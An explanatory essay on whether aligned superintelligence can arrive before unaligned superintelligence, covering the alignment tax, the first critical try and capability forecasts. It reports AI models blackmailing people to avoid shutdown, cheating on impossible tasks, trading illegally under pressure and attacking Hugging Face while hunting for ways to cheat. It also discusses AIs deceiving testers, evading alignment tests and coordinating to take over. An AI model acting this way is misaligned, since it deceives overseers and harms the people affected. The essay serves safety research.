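# Can Aligned Superintelligence Be Reached Before Unaligned Superintelligence Is Built?

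## What does the question mean, and where did it come from?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue what people intend. An aligned superintelligence reliably does what the people or institutions it works for, or humanity at large, want, and an unaligned one does not. The two could be equally capable and differ only in what they use their abilities for.

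The argument that unaligned superintelligence is dangerous does not assume malice. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, starts from the observation that more resources help with nearly any goal. A superintelligence with almost any goal would therefore have an incentive to take resources that humans now use, and to deceive or resist operators who tried to correct it.

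People may learn to build superintelligence before they learn to align it. Everyone able to build it would then have to wait until alignment caught up, and it is far from clear that they would. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Knowing how, building and launching

A superintelligence is buildable once at least one actor has both the knowledge and the resources to make it, whether or not anyone does. The knowledge can come first and spread more widely than the resources. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined this happening with nanotechnology, with plans for destructive self-replicating machines already on the Internet while only one laboratory had the equipment to make them. Instructions for building a superintelligence could likewise spread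 among groups that lack the chips to use them.

Building a superintelligent system means spending the resources to produce a working one. The system is launched when it begins to act in the world at scale, after which its effects may be irreversible. In principle, a developer could build a system, study it in isolation and delete it without ever launching it. But if the system is unaligned and far more intelligent than its developers, they may lose control over whether it launches, so restraint that starts only at launch may come too late.

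### Two dates and the gap between them

Let U be the date when someone can first build an unaligned superintelligence, and A the date when someone can build an aligned one with justified confidence that it is aligned. Then

gap = A − U.

A can hardly come before U, because a developer able to build an aligned superintelligence could almost always build the same machine with worse goals. The best case is therefore a tie. Soares and Fallenstein expected A to come after U, since they thought aligned design required additional theory that misaligned design did not. The dates in the table are invented.

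| Case | U | A | Gap | What safety requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment keeps pace | 2032 | 2032 | None | Developers choose the aligned version |
| Alignment comes late | 2032 | 2035 | Three years | Every capable actor holds off for three years |
| Alignment never comes | 2032 | Never | Never closes | Every capable actor holds off for good |

Even in the first row, work remains. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out that an actor who can develop a system safely may still choose to develop it unsafely. Carlsmith's term for the third row is "costly non-failure", in which humanity avoids losing control but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith ranks this outcome below success but well above catastrophe.

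People living through the cases in these rows would have trouble telling which one they were in. In 2034, the second and third cases could look exactly alike, with alignment still unsolved after two years of waiting and no sign of when that would change. U is also hard to observe. There may be no public event on the day some laboratory's methods and computing budget become sufficient, and the laboratory itself might find out only by going ahead.

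Neither date is wholly fixed. More alignment research can bring A forward, and limits on computing power can push U back. But no one can change the technical difficulty of alignment itself; Carlsmith describes a "problem profile" set by nature.

### Why an aligned system is not enough

A developer might build an aligned superintelligence by luck and be unable to tell. Suppose that a quarter of a developer's attempts would yield an aligned system, that every aligned system passes the developer's safety tests, and that a share *f* of the unaligned ones pass too. The probability that a system which has passed is in fact aligned is then

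0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75*f*).

If the tests let through 80% of unaligned systems, a system that passes has a 29% chance of being aligned, hardly better than the 25% the developer started with. If they let through 1%, the chance is 97%. These numbers are again made up. The system could be the same one in both cases, but with the weaker tests the developer would still be gambling by launching it. Even the better tests leave a 3% chance of disaster, which many people would think far too high.

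There are two reasons to expect *f* to be large for a superintelligence. First, an unaligned system that understood its situation would have an incentive to deceive its testers, and could behave well for as long as the test lasted. Second, optimisation finds solutions that testers did not think of. Soares and Fallenstein retell an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by trial and selection) had to produce an oscillator (a circuit that gives off a regular signal). The resulting circuit used the tracks of its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Anyone who judged the circuit by its output would have passed it, though it would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

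Soares and Fallenstein concluded that extensive testing plus a gut feeling would never be enough. They wanted developers to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. They compared this to chess, where nobody could have justified confidence in a program's rules of thumb, however well it played, before Claude Shannon described the game in terms of branching trees of moves.

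Some people who take the danger seriously don't accept this demanding standard. Carlsmith warns that too much emphasis on provable safety can draw effort away from less rigorous methods that would help more, and counts structured safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough, among the useful tools. A looser standard of evidence makes A come sooner but raises the chance that confidence in the system is misplaced.

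### Why everyone has to hold back

U is the date on which the first actor becomes able to build unaligned superintelligence. If that actor refrains, the next one able to build it could still do so. Bostrom made the general point in 2002 that most countries could ban a technology and still gain little safety if a few less scrupulous ones kept developing it, and that with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. Carlsmith applies this to AI developers, who differ in how cautious they are and how well they judge risk, and who each have reason to fear that another will gain power by moving first.

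A careful company that is ahead of the next developer can still act alone by slowing down and using its lead time to work on safety. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and notes that the company has only as much time as its lead provides. A six-month lead would not be enough if aligned superintelligence took three years longer to build than unaligned superintelligence.

Meanwhile, the number of capable actors grows as chips get cheaper and methods leak or improve. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, observes that tiny teams with limited resources can often outperform, within a few years, AI systems that once took enormous teams to build. Suppose each capable actor has a 5% chance per year of going ahead regardless. The probability that a single actor refrains for three years is 0.95³, or about 86%. If there is one such actor in the first year, three in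 the second and eight in the third, the total is twelve actor-years, and the probability that all of them refrain falls to 0.95¹², or about 54%. This calculation is simplified, because real developers watch one another and so their choices are not independent. An agreement could also lower the 5%, but it would be harder to maintain with eight parties than with one or two.

The number of capable actors won't necessarily grow. Nielsen himself gives the counterexample of ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. A rival might need well over a decade to match it. A similar bottleneck could keep the number of capable actors small for much of a gap.

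Reaching aligned superintelligence does not by itself end the danger, because an aligned system in one laboratory does nothing to align the systems its enemies build. Nielsen calls this the stability problem. The acute risk period, during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building unaligned AI, can therefore continue after aligned superintelligence is reached, which is why MIRI (2017) treated ending that period as a goal in its own right.

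### From Good's proviso to Bostrom's order of arrival

The fear that machines might take over is about as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, puts this prediction near the start of a timeline of such ideas. The British mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. An "ultraintelligent" machine, better than any human at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good favoured building one, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens by declaring that human survival depends on doing so early.

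Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Under this condition, people could switch the machine on before they knew how to control it, and it would then tell them how. Until it did, nothing would guarantee that it stayed docile. In the terms used above, Good was content to build at U and hoped that the machine would supply A. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would be no more a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

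Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that became MIRI, turned Good's proviso into a research problem in the early 2000s under the name Friendly AI. Friendliness meant, roughly, behaviour and outcomes that a person would regard as benevolent. *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, in The New Atlantis, recounts Yudkowsky's partial answer to the objection that people disagree about morals, which was that everyone can at least agree on avoiding apocalypse, so the programmers have one definite target. Yudkowsky later proposed giving the machine the goal of carrying out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. One argument for this was that rival groups would have less cause to fight over who built the machine first if the programmers had no more say over the outcome than anyone else.

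The term "differential technological development" comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, as Nielsen notes, though the idea of managing the order in which technologies arrive is older. Bostrom argued that a ban on a feasible and lucrative technology would probably be evaded, but that people could still influence how fast different technologies arrived and in what order. He used the term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The paper also describes a gap of this kind for nanotechnology, a "period of vulnerability" between the first dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences against them. It lists superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because superintelligence would help with the other dangers. Nielsen doubts that many people would list it there today, and takes the change as a sign of how hard it is to decide which technologies are protective. A seemingly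 defensive missile shield, for example, lets its owner strike first with less fear of retaliation.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still argued that superintelligence should preferably come before advanced nanotechnology, because it would reduce the risks of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce the risks of superintelligence. But he qualified the argument for getting superintelligence soon, which assumes that it is equally risky whenever people build it. He thought the risk would fall considerably over several decades, mainly because researchers would have longer to work on what the book calls the control problem. The book separates "state risks", which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a given condition, from "step risks", which attach to a single transition. An asteroid strike is a state risk because its chance grows with every year of exposure. Crossing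 a minefield is a step risk, and running across it twice as fast does not halve the danger. If creating superintelligence is mostly a step risk, the danger depends mainly on how well prepared people are when they create it.

Bostrom also considered a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything at once. It would change only when things happen. If AI capability and alignment research both doubled their pace, U and A would both come sooner and fewer years would separate them, but the same amount of alignment work would remain undone at U. Reducing that amount requires alignment research to speed up relative to AI capability.

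Bostrom considered the order in which superintelligence and other inventions arrive. The question of whether aligned superintelligence can come before unaligned superintelligence applies the same reasoning within a single technology. This is harder because the two kinds share most of their parts. Soares and Fallenstein recognized the difficulty in the same year as Bostrom's book, warning that people might build powerful AI long before they had the tools to use it safely.

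### Three factors

Carlsmith supplies a vocabulary for what people can do about this. It treats AI capability as a single line. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has made so far, and a safety range, which extends to the most powerful system it could make safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three factors decide whether it stays there.

- **Safety progress** is growth in the ability to develop a given level of AI capability safely. It extends the range, and it is what brings A closer.
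- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to measure and forecast how dangerous the next step in development would be. It includes tests for dangerous abilities as well as forecasts of what a larger training run will produce.
- **Capability restraint** means deliberately slowing, stopping or steering AI development so that safety work can catch up. A company's own caution counts, and so do treaties and limits on chips.

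Carlsmith illustrates these factors with an expedition into a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) and a weak flashlight that shows some of it (risk evaluation). They also need the self-control to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). The factors depend on one another. Without the flashlight, the explorers don't know where to point the lamp, and without self-control, they get little benefit from either tool.

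The picture is deliberately crude, as Carlsmith says. Capability doesn't really fall along one line, and safety is a matter of degree. Someone who thinks AI development is safe by default would put no limit on the range. The largest simplification is treating all developers as a single expedition. In reality, each developer has its own frontier and range, and even if most stay within their range, they are still exposed to the risk created by one that goes beyond its own.

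## Why might unaligned superintelligence become buildable first?

Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Aaron Scher of MIRI said so in an interview on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests models at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan" for it, as Singh (2026) reports in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* But nobody can build a superintelligence yet either, so we can't infer from this which ability will come first. Anyone arguing that unaligned superintelligence will become buildable first has to show that alignment will still be unsolved when everything else needed to build a superintelligence is ready.

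### What logic settles and what it leaves open

The rule that aligned superintelligence cannot become buildable before unaligned superintelligence assumes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that great intelligence can go with almost any set of goals. MIRI set out this thesis in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), and today's systems fit it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that an evil version of the company's model Claude would be just as smart and pretty easy to make.

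Logic says nothing about the size of the gap. To get one at all, the argument needs premises about the world:

1. **Extra work.** Aligning a superintelligence takes work that merely building one does not.
2. **Poor transfer.** Methods that developers test on weak systems may fail on strong ones.
3. **No retries.** The first dangerous failure may be impossible to undo.
4. **Weak incentives.** Capability earns money and gives quick feedback, while alignment gives less of both.

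Extra work alone does not produce a gap, because people can do it early. Suppose superintelligence becomes buildable at the start of 2032 and alignment needs six years of research. If researchers began at the start of 2026 and nothing held them up, they would finish just in time. Now suppose the last two years of research need experiments on powerful systems that don't exist until 2031. The work then ends in 2033, leaving a gap of one year. If a shortage of money also halves the pace of the first four years of research, that part lasts until 2034 and the whole ends in 2036, leaving a gap of four years. The dates are invented to show how the premises combine. Poor transfer forces some of the work to wait, and weak incentives slow the rest. If there are no retries, developers can't finish the job by building a superintelligence and seeing what goes wrong.

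### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra time and money a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to align a system. MIRI's 2013 list included an early version of this idea, the "large bounded extra difficulty" of Friendliness. MIRI argued that getting the goals right would take a lot of cleverness, and that the rest of the machine would have to be designed cleanly enough for those goals to survive a billion rounds of self-modification. A sloppier machine, such as one that rewrote itself by trial and selection, might start an intelligence explosion without preserving any goals. MIRI concluded that a careful project would need some advantage over careless ones. The general claim doesn't depend on MIRI's picture of self-rewriting programs, which differ greatly from the neural networks engineers now train on data.

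Yudkowsky later estimated how much time alignment adds. *Aligning adds time* (2017) compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned system, and the other cuts every possible corner. He claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The careful project would therefore take at least eighteen months if the careless one took one year, and at least twelve years if the careless one took ten.

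Most of the support comes from other kinds of engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and much of the cost of a rocket goes into stopping it from exploding. Yudkowsky also lists extra work and delays specific to AI. A careful team would have to build extra parts for monitoring the system, wait for people to approve its major actions, and stop work when something happened that nobody could explain. The team would also have to overbuild everything, because it couldn't know in advance which part would come close to failing.

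The comparisons make some tax very likely, but they are a poor guide to its size. A rocket that explodes is useless even to a careless builder, who therefore has to do much of the safety work anyway. The same may be true of AI, since a developer who cares only about profit still needs a model that follows instructions. Some recent fixes have also taken little effort. Leike reports that a modest amount of extra training material almost eliminated a worrying class of behaviour in tests, including blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. However, humans could still read the work of those models. *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic's plan for more capable systems, allows that aligning a model at the level of a human expert might turn out to be enormously slow and expensive.

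### Tests on systems that cannot yet win

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into a "Before" period, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and an "After" period, when it could do so if it preferred to. Researchers can safely test alignment methods only in the first period, but need them to work in the second.

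An AI that behaves well while people can still stop it may behave differently once they can't. Suppose you try out your colleague Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. He behaves well, but the townspeople were watching and could have thrown him out, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to get around this problem by tricking an AI into believing it had a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this tests only an AI weak enough to be fooled, and that a superintelligence, or a successor designed by an earlier AI, may think quite differently.

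In one thought experiment, aliens offer Earth great wealth for a successful interstellar delivery and destruction for a failed one. Physicists who knew only Newton's mechanics would have had overwhelming evidence for their theory, but it would have failed at speeds close to that of light. Almost the only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

A reply in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that the two periods differ but doubts that they must differ in a way that matters. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The objection is fair, because a change of conditions doesn't by itself make failure likely. Anyone predicting failure has to show that something relevant changes.

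As an AI system becomes more capable, it seems to gain options it never had before, and people seem to lose the ability to check its work. In an analogy retold in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Ajeya Cotra compares people in this position to a child who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can interview the candidates but can't see through a clever dishonest one.

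The premise that alignment methods may fail to transfer has wide support, including from researchers who are hopeful about alignment. Leike says that the field is still working "on easy mode" because people can understand what models produce. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but still considers the problem hard and unsolved. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that a lot of things start breaking down once models are very superhuman. The dispute is over how likely the methods are to fail, and the examples of Bob and the machine in Australia can't settle that.

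### The first critical try

Yudkowsky calls the first occasion on which an unaligned system could kill everyone the "first critical try". Developers may have survived thousands of earlier failures, but they have to succeed on this try, and they may not know that it is happening. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle, and that with unlimited retries ordinary science would probably solve it eventually.

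The phrase "first critical try" is hard to define precisely. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties it to the first time that AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. This could happen in four ways, some easier to prevent than others.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Can people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
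| Unilateral | One AI could take over alone | Possibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over by working together | Harder, because restraining one powerful AI may require other powerful AIs |
| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose control if several AIs sought power at about the same time, even without a common plan | Harder still, because cutting off communication between AIs would not be enough |
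| Long-term correlation | The same, but with the attempts spread over a long period | Easier than the short-term case, because people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

Carlsmith thinks developers should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over on its own, but he expects that some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over by coordinating if development continues unabated. Letting several superintelligences police one another therefore doesn't remove the "first critical try", the first time safety depends on AIs not choosing to take over when they could. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that the policing scheme itself would have to work the first time.

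Having only one chance doesn't make failure likely. Carlsmith points out that the first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, yet nobody worries about it. The Apollo engineers landed on the Moon at the first attempt because they had learned enough from tests with lower stakes. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* makes a similar argument about bridges, which engineers don't have to build a hundred times before one stands. The lack of retries is alarming only if tests on weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones, because developers would then have no safe way to find out what they got wrong.

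### Money and feedback

A company can sell a more capable model as soon as it is ready. Developers can also measure capability directly in many fields, for example by running a program's tests or putting a proof through a proof checker. They have no such test for whether a system would still behave well if it could get away with behaving badly.

The qualities customers pay for may add to the danger. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to extinction risk, argues that people want AI that can carry out long, difficult projects, and that a system good at this will tenaciously find ways around obstacles, which could include its operators.

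As an example of the trouble with feedback, Leike says Anthropic's researchers spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise models on "hard fuzzy tasks", where it is difficult to say what a good answer is, and made little progress. Once people can no longer follow what a model does, Leike expects alignment work to feel like trying to raise their score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust. Alignment researchers do have some scores to work with today. In automated auditing, for example, one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike says the method is imperfect but has been useful in guiding the work.

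Alignment researchers receive feedback, but it gets worse as AI systems become more capable, which is when researchers need it most. Their shortage of money is easier to fix, because governments and donors can fund research that customers won't pay for.

### Could alignment come with capability?

If a developer could align AI with little extra work while making it more capable, aligned superintelligence would come at about the same time as unaligned superintelligence. There are three main reasons to think so.

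One reason alignment might come easily is that language models learn from people. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered the game of Go by playing against itself, and it was unclear how anyone would teach human values to a machine trained that way. But language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of human values. *Alignment By Default* (2020), by John Wentworth, gave about a 10% chance that continued ordinary progress of this kind would produce aligned AI. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher at Redwood Research, is much more confident. His *Alignment will happen by default* (2025) argues that models learn what is good and bad from text, that a little more training then makes them good, and that each aligned model can help supervise the next.

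Garriga-Alonso reinterprets some experiments that had worried people. In one, by the testing group Apollo Research, a model playing a stock trader traded illegally on inside information under pressure from its managers. It almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, and almost always did when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model was trying to please its managers and had guessed that they wanted the trade. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity. Lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the model didn't learn to fool the detector.

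Readers of the post had counterexamples. One had asked a model for quotations from a document and received a series of invented ones, made to look like what the reader wanted. Others replied that some of these may have been simple errors. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even when told to report that the task was impossible. A 2026 incident is harder to explain away. OpenAI gave its agents security problems that were sometimes impossible, and hundreds of them, while looking for ways to cheat, together mounted a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026). The attack was far from what OpenAI intended, though it was not an attempt to take over the world.

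MIRI's general reply is that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. Even if training on human text made superintelligence aligned by default, someone would still have to check that it was aligned.

Commercial pressure is another reason for hope, but a limited one, because customers can only reward behaviour they see. A company whose models lie or ignore instructions will lose customers, so it has to pay for some alignment work whatever it thinks of the larger danger. Leike notes that OpenAI's and Google's models became better aligned in 2025 at around the same time as Anthropic's, which is what commercial pressure would produce, although other causes could also explain it. But a system that was docile only while this suited its purposes would sell just as well as an aligned one. Companies and customers also learn from failures, which they could not do if a failure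 killed everyone. Ordinary customers seem unlikely to demand enough safety, either. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, thinks companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to reach the levels of risk that people accept from, for instance, nuclear reactors.

The remaining reason is that progress has been gradual. Garriga-Alonso argues that new models are expensive, improve slowly during training and are only a little better than their predecessors, so no single model will suddenly be able to take over, and developers can learn from many failed attempts at alignment. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* turns this into a procedure in which developers train a model and examine it with several largely independent methods. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They continue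 to monitor the model after release.

Retraining until a model passes alignment tests works less well when alignment is harder. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of producing an aligned model, aligned models always pass the tests, and 2% of unaligned models also pass. The first model to pass then has about an 85% chance of being aligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, that chance falls to about 34% with the same tests. Repeated training can also make the tests less reliable. Anthropic warns that each round selects slightly for models that evade them, and that two or three poor tests might fail after only a handful of rounds.

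The procedure is meant for systems about as capable as human experts, and Anthropic expects its assumptions to start failing for substantially superhuman ones. It hopes that AI will be doing much of the research by then. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* that their case doesn't depend on fast progress. They argue that however long the approach takes, AIs weak enough to study safely will differ in critical ways from the first ones that take us past the point of no return. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* concedes more to the optimists, assuming informative experiments, working defences and somewhat nice AIs. It argues that the outcome is still bad, because nobody solves alignment completely and groups of partly aligned AIs end up dominating the solar system.

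Gradual progress is still the most serious of these objections because it weakens two premises. Alignment methods are more likely to transfer across a small step in capability than a large one, and an AI only slightly stronger than its predecessors is less likely to gain a decisive advantage. But gradual progress helps only if developers stop when a step goes badly and have time to learn why. Leike, who relies on small steps, also warns that AI research done by AI might leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

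### Could the gap stay open for ever?

Some people think that alignment will never catch up. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in a 2022 paper that people already can't understand how AI works or predict what it will do, and that this will get worse as AI grows more intelligent. Tamlyn Hunt builds on this argument in an opinion piece for Scientific American, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt argues that no method of control is certain to work, and that a superintelligence will find any flaw, however small. Hunt concludes that safety research does harm, because it encourages people to build more powerful AI in the belief that somebody will have a solution in time.

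Hunt's point is strong against locking up a hostile superintelligence, but it doesn't show that nobody could build one that wasn't hostile. A superintelligence that searches for holes in its controls is already unaligned. People who can't predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will beat them, so it is possible to know what outcome a system will reach without knowing how it will get there. The opacity of today's neural networks also doesn't show that every possible design must be opaque.

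*The control problem* cites a mathematical argument by Forrest Landry that draws on Rice's theorem. The theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. If "safe" is such a property, no test can sort all programs into safe and unsafe. But developers need only one program that they can show to be safe, and they may choose a design that makes this easier. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, which programmers already write. It also doesn't provide a way to find such a design for a superintelligence, or even to define "safe" mathematically.

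Yampolskiy is right that we can't be certain a superintelligence will be safe. Leike replied to Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and a solution only has to be good enough. This is reasonable, but the standard may have to be very high. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century, while a yearly chance of one in ten thousand adds up to about 1%. If people insisted on certainty, aligned superintelligence would never be reached, but the impossibility arguments don't rule it out under any lower standard. Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of success from 1% to perhaps 2%, which is very pessimistic but still allows for success.

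### A short gap can be enough

Unaligned superintelligence might become buildable first even if alignment is far from impossible. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, once drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with the steam engine near the easy end. Hubinger thinks developers can solve a problem that hard, but the history of the steam engine gives some reason to doubt it.

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. Pumps don't need brakes, but vehicles do, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot neglected to include them when he built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. He is said to have driven it into a wall. Brakes were not a hard problem, and later builders added them. But if the first crash of a steam vehicle had killed everyone on Earth, Cugnot would have failed even though the problem was easy to solve.

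The same could happen with AI. A developer might align a model slightly below the dangerous level, check it thoroughly and scale it up. The old methods might then fail on the new model because of a fault that a few weeks of work would have fixed. But the new model is clever enough to hide the fault, so the developer doesn't get the chance to fix it.

Alternatively, the developer may know how to align the system but need three more months to do it. If a rival is six weeks behind, the developer may launch the unaligned version to keep its lead. In both cases, the aligned system would be ready weeks or months after the unaligned one. Easier alignment would shorten that delay, but a developer could still launch without waiting.

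### What would weaken the argument?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's story. The objection is fair against anyone who assumes every well-behaved model will misbehave once it gets the chance, but less fair against the story's individual premises.

Whether there is a gap depends mainly on extra work and poor transfer. If alignment took no extra work, or if researchers could finish and check that work in advance, aligned superintelligence would become buildable at the same time as unaligned superintelligence. The lack of retries makes the gap dangerous because developers can't close it by trial and error. Weak incentives make the gap longer, but the argument could hold without them.

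The premise that alignment takes extra work would look weaker if the best-aligned version of each new model were regularly also the most capable and the cheapest to train. A careless developer would then gain nothing by skipping alignment work.

To test whether alignment methods transfer to stronger models, researchers could fix a set of methods, record how well they expect them to work on a much stronger model, and then try them. The most useful tests would involve work that the model's supervisors couldn't check but other people could. A long run of correct predictions, including predictions of failure, would be good evidence that the methods carry over, but not conclusive evidence, because the step from the last safe system to the first dangerous one would still be untested. Newton's mechanics also made correct predictions for a long time, but it fails at speeds close to that of light.

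The belief that there will be no second chance would weaken if defenders repeatedly contained AIs much stronger than their own, including groups that researchers had trained to work together against them. The argument about incentives would also weaken if large customers started to accept slower or less capable systems in return for better evidence of safety, or if someone found a trustworthy way to score the alignment of a system whose work no human can follow.

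## Is alignment keeping pace with capability?

Forecasters have published many dates for milestones near the point when unaligned superintelligence becomes buildable, but almost none for when aligned superintelligence does. We can't compare the two dates directly, so most of the evidence on alignment comes from tests of current models. The best models of late 2026 cheat far less than many of their rivals, and developers have better tools for monitoring them. But these gains are in models that people can still supervise, and there is little sign that anyone is close to aligning a superintelligence.

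### When could someone build a superintelligence?

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of the forecasters think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

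Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

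They then extended the trend in several ways. If AI's "research taste" (roughly, its skill in choosing which ideas to pursue) keeps improving at a constant rate, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extrapolating people's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure. These dates are fairly close together, but they are not independent, because several rest on one company's recent record.

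The group's forecasts have also swung widely. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, had superintelligence arriving in late 2027. By the end of 2025, the group's model pointed to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Less than a year later, the group gave roughly even odds of something close to superintelligence before 2028.

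The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group is somewhat too confident about the same Superhuman AI Researcher. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, instead forecasts "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains as an AI able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In September 2026, Legg was still comfortable with a 50% chance of this by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported that Legg raised the figure to 65% in November, after a run of scientific results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude.

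Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with every cognitive ability that humans have, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity. In December 2025 he thought it was five to ten years away, and by October 2026 only two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Gary Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts this definition and sides with the December forecast.

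| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| thezvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under | November 2026 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Hassabis | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
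| Marcus | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | Not this decade | June 2026 |

Marcus wrote before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof doesn't refute him, because proving an old conjecture is different from inventing a new theory, but it is a much greater feat than solving the puzzles Hassabis had dismissed in January.

None of these is a forecast of U, which comes before a superintelligence appears. But every milestone in the table falls short of an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, so U is later than the table suggests. How much later depends on how long the steps in between take. In December 2025 Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, with superintelligence later still. Lifland and colleagues expect the steps to be much shorter because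 AIs that do research would build their own successors.

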